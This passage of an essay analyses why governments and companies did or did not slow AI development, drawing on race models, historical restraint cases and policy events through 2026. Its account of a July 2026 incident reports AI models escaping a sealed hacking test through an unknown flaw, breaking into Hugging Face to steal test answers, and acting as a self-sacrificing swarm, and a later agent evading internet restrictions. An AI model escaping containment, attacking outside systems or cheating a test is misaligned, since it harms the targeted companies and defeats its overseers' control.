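| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger, because a team that will probably lose anyway has little to lose by cutting safety. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Less enmity always reduces the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust and merging teams. The model also raises a problem for the officials and companies that wanted to measure progress in AI, because showing everybody who is ahead increases the risk unless somebody uses the measurements to restrain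 the race.

### A race with a referee

The model has no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take more care than the equilibrium implies, but nobody in the model can enforce such an agreement. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a reader suggested that Armstrong add a government regulator.

If a law required both teams in the first example to keep safety at 0.8 or above, both would choose 0.8. The risk of disaster would fall from 50 to 20 per cent, and each team's chance of success would rise from 25 to 40 per cent.

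If the law binds only one team and the other (perhaps in another country) knows it, the free team does best with a safety level of about 0.69. It wins about 60 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 27 per cent. Even the regulated team succeeds more often than in the unregulated race, 31 per cent of the time, because the free team has less reason to hurry against a slower opponent. But if skill matters much less (µ = 0.2), the regulated team wins only about 4 per cent of races and does slightly worse than without the law. Whether a country would lose by regulating first therefore depends on how much speed developers gain from shortcuts, which nobody had measured for AI.

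The model also leaves out time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a static game, in which teams can't watch one another and respond. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development over multiple rounds, so a short race can differ from one that takes decades. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before outsiders see what companies can do internally. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break an agreed pace, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

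Grace questioned whether AI was an arms race. In her simplest game, a side loses 1 unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then added a chance that everybody loses 10 units if anyone builds. If that chance is 50 per cent, each side does best by copying the other. Below 45 per cent, each should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90 per cent, neither should ever build.

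On those numbers, a government that accepted the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent would race. But Grace points out that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the lower threshold falls below 1 per cent, and at a 5 per cent risk a government should wait as long as its rival waits, but still build if the rival builds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which is another reason to doubt that it serves a country's interests. If this is right, governments willing to wait mainly needed a way to check that others were waiting too.

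### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 a student of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The scientist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, and Berg's laboratory held off. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had joined genes from different sources and copied them in *E. coli*. Worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act.

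In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". AI safety advocates' case had the same weakness, but Berg's group could specify exactly which experiments to postpone.

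According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied with the pause. Participants at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 decided to let most work resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. No federal law followed, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money.

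Rivalry did not prevent the pause. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that some European biologists suspected the Americans of keeping a promising field to themselves. But Britain set up its own expert committee the day after the letter appeared, and European scientists worked to align their rules with the American ones. The scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate. Berg later explained, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that they feared a public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on their field.

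Commercial interest was harder to restrain. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) records that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept studying the results after learning of the breach. The new company Genentech avoided the guidelines by building an artificial gene. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, once experience suggested that the dangers were small.

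### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998, and Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and Congress never passed a federal ban, but nobody has produced a verified human clone.

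Grace cites human cloning and genetic modification as evidence that countries can hold back without an explicit agreement, even from something that might make them more competitive. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. But cloning was easy to refuse. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few people wanted a cloned child, and companies could not expect to earn much from producing one. Researchers could also keep studying cloned cells in countries that banned only reproductive cloning.

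### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of production, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

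The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, opposed losing its veto, and distrusted inspectors. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

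This failure is the strongest precedent for the view that two rival powers could not have agreed to slow AI. Each government could say it favoured control, but neither would give up its advantage first. Stalin was already building a bomb, so he may never have intended to accept any plan with real inspections.

Later efforts were more successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at limiting the superpowers' arsenals. Inspectors could monitor uranium and the large plants that enrich it. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, according to AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

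### Nuclear power and modified crops

Profitable technologies can slow down too. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how public opposition and safety rules held back nuclear power from around 1970. Italy banned it. The group estimates that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost of a plant by a steady fraction. With fewer plants being built, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, so limits on use also slowed the technology's development.

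Regulators could restrict technologies with such large benefits partly because the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong but seldom credits them when it goes well. A successful slowdown can do harm. AI Impacts, for example, considers the nuclear rules a grave mistake.

European governments held back genetically modified crops in a similar way. The EU approved no new ones between late 1998 and 2004, while American farmers planted them widely. By 2022 European farmers were growing only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. Europe acted without waiting for its competitors to do the same, but it could not stop them from growing the crops, and it went on importing modified soya for animal feed. A government worried about its own fields can tolerate that, but restricting a technology at home gives little protection against a danger that one developer abroad could impose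 on everybody.

| Case | Who asked | Who could enforce | What they gave up | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in the field | The NIH, through funding | Certain experiments | Seven months, then strict rules until 1978 |
| Human cloning | Governments and ethicists | National courts and medical regulators | Little of commercial value | Since 1997 |
| Baruch Plan | The United States | A proposed UN authority | Nothing, as it never took effect | It never began |
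| Nuclear power | Public campaigners | National safety regulators | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Decades, varying by country |

### Whether the examples are picked for their success

Grace lists many more technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need further study. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet.

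A list like this can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for technologies that people held back from, so it is likely to miss failed attempts at restraint like the Baruch Plan. Maas replies that restraint may instead be undercounted, because people remember the weapons that states built more readily than the ones they didn't, and historians may assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both biases could be real. A fairer test would take every technology that a sizeable group asked governments to slow and count how many governments did slow.

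Some of these cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas mentions the view that American drivers abandoned early electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is related. Even if society loses a great deal without a technology, nobody was strongly tempted to develop it if no company or government could have collected the benefit.

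A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a later essay by Grace, argues that no example on her list combines the three obstacles AI faces: the risk lacks scientific consensus and political weight, stopping superintelligence would have massive economic costs, and countries would have to coordinate quickly. Another reader answers that many past cases involved high costs or global coordination, and that the lack of consensus means only that advocates have not won the argument yet. This reader has a fair point about each obstacle alone, but doesn't give a case with all three.

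*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. The comparison is a good argument against stopping all AI, but a weaker one against limiting the largest experiments, which would not have affected most uses of AI.

### What a government could have enforced

Maas identifies features of technologies that have helped a country or company hold back on its own. These include long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. How easily a government could have enforced a limit also changed between 2015 and 2022.

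| Feature | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | A few companies, with many universities close behind | About a dozen organisations with language models as large as GPT-3 |
| Equipment | Often a few ordinary graphics processors | About a thousand specialised chips for a month, for a model like GPT-3 |
| Work that officials could single out | None that researchers agreed on | The largest training runs |
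| Products at stake | Search, advertising, translation | The same, plus early language-model services |

In 2015 AI resembled molecular biology in that a fairly small community knew who was doing the leading work. But AI companies paid for their own research, so the field had no equivalent of the NIH, and it had no agreed list of experiments to postpone. Inspection would also have been difficult because, as AI Impacts observes, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

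By 2022 the largest models needed scarce, bulky equipment, which made AI somewhat more like nuclear energy. Nvidia designed most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that print their finest patterns. All three operated in the United States or in places friendly to it. That October the US government used China's dependence on these companies to restrict its access to advanced chips. It could also have used records of chip sales to find large data centres at home, and required a licence for the biggest training runs.

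Such a rule would have been only partly effective. Chips already sold would have been hard to trace, and better methods would have let developers do more with fewer of them. Developers could also have trained models in secret. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it, and such delays make an agreed pace difficult to keep. The number of developers was also a problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes, however, had far too few chips to train the largest models.

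AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, no other developer had shown a comparable general-purpose language model, so a licensing office would have had one company to inspect. In July 2022, an international group of researchers published a model the size of GPT-3 for anyone to download, and no government could have recalled the copies.

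## What happened after ChatGPT, and which explanations it supports

ChatGPT made AI harder to restrain because many more companies began building similar systems. It also removed some obstacles advocates had faced. The public saw what AI could do, advocates openly asked for a slowdown, and eventually some developers did too. The five explanations predict different responses to these changes.

| Explanation | Prediction after 2022 | What would count against it |
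|---|---|---|
| Warnings sped AI up through the companies | Louder warnings lead worried people to found or fund more laboratories | Worried people slow the industry or stay out of it |
| Advocates seldom asked for a slowdown | Governments act once somebody asks clearly | Clear requests meet the same refusal |
| The evidence did not justify a slowdown | Doubters change their minds as AI behaves more dangerously | Policy moves against the evidence |
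| Governments wanted AI to go faster | Governments refuse, except where a restriction serves their own power | A leading AI power slows its own companies for safety |
| Legislatures act on visible, present harm | Little happens until an accident, then lawmakers act quickly | Laws against disasters that have not happened, or no law after an alarming accident |

Some of these predictions overlap. A refusal in 2023 to slow AI development fits three of the explanations, because AI had not yet caused a disaster, experts still disagreed about the danger, and governments were still competing.

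### A request for a six-month pause

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked only for research. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. This was step 5 on the scale of requests, though the pause was temporary and covered only the largest systems. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk, and the total later passed 31,000.

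No major developer paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not commit to a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. When the six months ran out, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described AI development as "still charging ahead". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no new laws had passed either.

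Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) quotes him as saying that people had been afraid to voice their anxiety in case others called them Luddites, and that he wanted to make them feel safe discussing a slowdown. He said this after the pause had failed, but his account matches what Katja Grace had described the previous December. Tegmark also cited a new poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

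Musk was less consistent. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter appeared. As in 2015, he responded to the danger by starting a laboratory, but this time he was also asking existing laboratories to stop.

### Summits and disclosure rules

Governments did more about advanced AI in 2023 than in all the years before. On 30 October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits the companies would set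 themselves.

In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht attributes much of this success to timing. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, and safety advocates were among the few people who could explain it, and they gave their advice along with the explanation. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly before he founded Britain's institute and held the summit.

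This suggests that advocates had missed an opportunity by asking for so little before 2022. But they made their requests only months after ChatGPT's release, so nobody can tell how much of the response was due to the requests. The measures also fell well short of a slowdown, since Biden's order required a report and the companies' promises had no legal force.

Anthony Aguirre of FLI thought China offered better proof that governments could delay AI. He told Axios that Beijing's approval process for chatbots had already held up their release. China's government was trying to lead the world in AI by 2030, so a state can delay a technology even when it wants more of it, at least when officials fear losing political control.

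### A bill that reached a governor's desk

California's SB 1047 was the closest thing to the test that advocates had never run before the boom. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and an AI safety group co-sponsored it. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

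OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously favoured it after amendments. The legislature passed it that August, although no AI system had caused a disaster of the kind it described. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

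A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the provisions on general-purpose AI that diplomats first drafted in 2022 began to apply in August 2025. All of these are step 3 measures, and none limits the size of the models a company can train.

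### Washington changes direction

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, so senators did not want to leave AI entirely unregulated, but they did not replace the ban with federal rules.

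The main change after Biden signed his executive order was in who governed. The evidence of danger had not weakened, and advocates were still asking policymakers to act. Leicht argues that AI safety had come to look like a Democratic cause, which made it a target for Republicans, but that Democrats did not care enough to defend it. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but ranked them far below other issues.

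The reversal is therefore hard to explain by weak evidence or by the advocates' silence. It fits the view that governments wanted speed, but international rivalry alone didn't decide the policy. Biden's administration also wanted the United States to lead in AI and had tightened the chip controls on China, yet it accepted reporting and testing.

### The developers ask for help

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It did so after disclosing that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their own successors.

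The accident came in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models inside a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Nobody was hurt, but AI agents had now escaped a developer's control and attacked another company's computers.

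On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to check that everybody complied.

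Their reason was the kind of competition that Armstrong and his colleagues had modelled in 2013. The model had no outside party to enforce rules on the competitors, and the statement was a request for one.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had acted as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

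He also wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models could not yet act coherently or deceive people well, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was applying to 2023 an argument that sceptics had made in 2016, and he has now given it up because of new evidence.

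Amodei's account leaves out Tegmark's reason for wanting the pause, which was to let governments catch up. That did not depend on having dangerous models to study. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the timing, since a coordinated slowdown now would help the leading companies, including his own, stay ahead.

### How much the companies slowed

Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. These were real slowdowns by a company that would lose money from them, but they were temporary, and OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart.

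In November Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he gives no values for the thresholds. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. These proposals resemble the conditional policy that White House advisers could have drawn up in 2016.

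Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it had just held a record-breaking initial public offering.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about Amodei's offer. The Swedish mathematician, who had supported Metzinger in the European expert group, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and said the offer was like slowing down to 85. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, which he considered an optimistic assumption, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total, whereas 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

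Amodei says Anthropic leads so that it can pull its competitors towards safer practices, and he admits that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to this whole strategy, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race. Landau-Taylor made the same charge about the companies' founding.

### What politicians did with the alarm

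Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, signed an accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

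Yet the same administration had already held back American products. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. Over the next few months officials restricted several new models. Anthropic withdrew two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They began before any model had escaped, so the explanation can't be visible harm, but it could be national security, as it was for the chip controls of 2022.

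Members of Congress responded more to the accident. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a matching one in the House the next day. The House bill would also halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

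Before 2022, nobody had put such a precise request to Congress, with a threshold, a penalty and an agency to enforce it. Both bills were still in committee in November.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. ControlAI, whose briefings had already won over more than 100 lawmakers, had drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would create criminal offences and oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round the human authorities.

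Officials could not safely wait for a system to meet that definition, since by then it might be too late to stop it. The bill therefore relies on monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could go into building such a system. The bill's effect would depend largely on what officials counted as a precursor. A computing threshold like Casar's is easier to check but may cover harmless models.

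More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. His government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The bill was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without the government's support, and such bills rarely become law. Its first full debate was scheduled for 13 November, and it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

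The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics, so four Republicans would be enough. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against their own president.

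Lawmakers had also not agreed on a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes competing proposals for safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and "kill switches". Public pressure had grown, and 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll said that AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow it. Irreplaceable, a new group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, had begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all work on frontier AI.

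### Whether early warnings cost advocates their credibility

Some critics blame the advocates for part of this resistance. In 2023 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the pause letter's writers were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their standing with the people building AI. Hoffman would have been among those asked to stop, but people inside the safety movement made the same complaint.

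Leicht compares the problem to the boy who cried wolf. To justify strict rules on technology that does not exist yet, campaigners have to describe the danger vividly. They usually add that any one disaster is unlikely, but busy politicians remember only the disaster. He says this led some officials to see the risk from AI and engineered diseases as much more urgent than it was, and they trusted the campaigners less when tests suggested that AI's biological abilities were still limited. By May 2024, a Bloomberg columnist had declared the AI safety movement dead in The Irish Times (*To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, 2024), partly because markets were at record highs and top journals were not publishing models of the end of the world.

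One reply is that a few years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against a warning of this kind. If an advocate correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, spread evenly over 50 years, three years without one would still be 99.7 per cent likely. Record share prices are also weak evidence, because an investor who bets on human extinction can't collect. This reply works better against the columnist than against Leicht, who argues about what politicians remember, and it doesn't help anyone who gave a date. In 2023, for instance, Tegmark cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026.

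Events since then are stronger evidence against the argument that earlier warnings used up politicians' trust. If it were right, politicians should have doubted the warnings of 2026 more than those of 2023, but lawmakers in two countries responded by introducing bans. Those lawmakers were also listening to the heads of the AI companies, who had credibility of their own, so the advocates may still have lost some of theirs. The argument also explains very little about the years before ChatGPT, when officials had few predictions to hold against anyone.

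### How the explanations score

| Explanation | Score | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings sped AI up through the companies | Partly supported | Musk and Amodei warned of the danger while building AI | OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training |
| Advocates seldom asked for a slowdown | Supported for modest rules only | Summits, reporting rules and the vote for SB 1047 followed open requests | Governments refused a pause in 2023 and bans in 2026 |
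| The evidence did not justify a slowdown | Supported for developers | Amodei changed his mind and said why | The American reversal of 2025 |
| Governments wanted AI to go faster | Best supported for a slowdown | Refusals in Washington and London despite accidents and alarm | Governments accepted binding rules on disclosure |
| Legislatures act on visible, present harm | Supported for attention, not yet for laws | The rush of bills after the Hugging Face attack | SB 1047 passed, and SB 53 became law, before any disaster |

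The Hugging Face attack supports two explanations, because an accident is both a visible harm and new evidence about how AI behaves. The order of events helps to separate them. Anthropic asked for a pause mechanism in June, before the attack, and cited measurements of its own work, so developers were responding to evidence rather than to harm. Wiblin thinks the two events that did most to build support in Congress were the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. The resignation harmed nobody, so even in Congress a dramatic warning may build some of the support that an accident would.

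Trump's refusal is also ambiguous. It fits the view that governments want speed, but one visible accident without casualties may have been too small to persuade him. Wiblin guesses that changing the president's mind, or finding the votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking. If a worse accident led Trump to accept a slowdown, that would favor the explanation based on visible harm over the one based on what governments want.

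The concern for power that led officials to speed up AI could also lead them to slow it down if they continue to treat it as a national security threat. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as such a threat. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 are an early example.

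### Stakes that grew after 2022

Refusals since ChatGPT are weak evidence about what governments would have done earlier, because slowing AI has become far more expensive. In 2016 OpenAI was still a nonprofit that relied on donors, and if Obama had slowed AI, he would have annoyed a few companies that earned most of their money from other businesses. By July 2026, according to Axios, about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth was in those shares. Slowing the industry then risked a crash that would have hurt millions of pension savers.

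Other conditions have become more favourable. Officials in 2016 had no escaped agents to investigate, no chief executives asking for limits and no polls in which most people thought AI was moving too fast. Neither Trump's refusal nor a law passed by the next Congress would therefore prove whether such a law had been possible under Obama.
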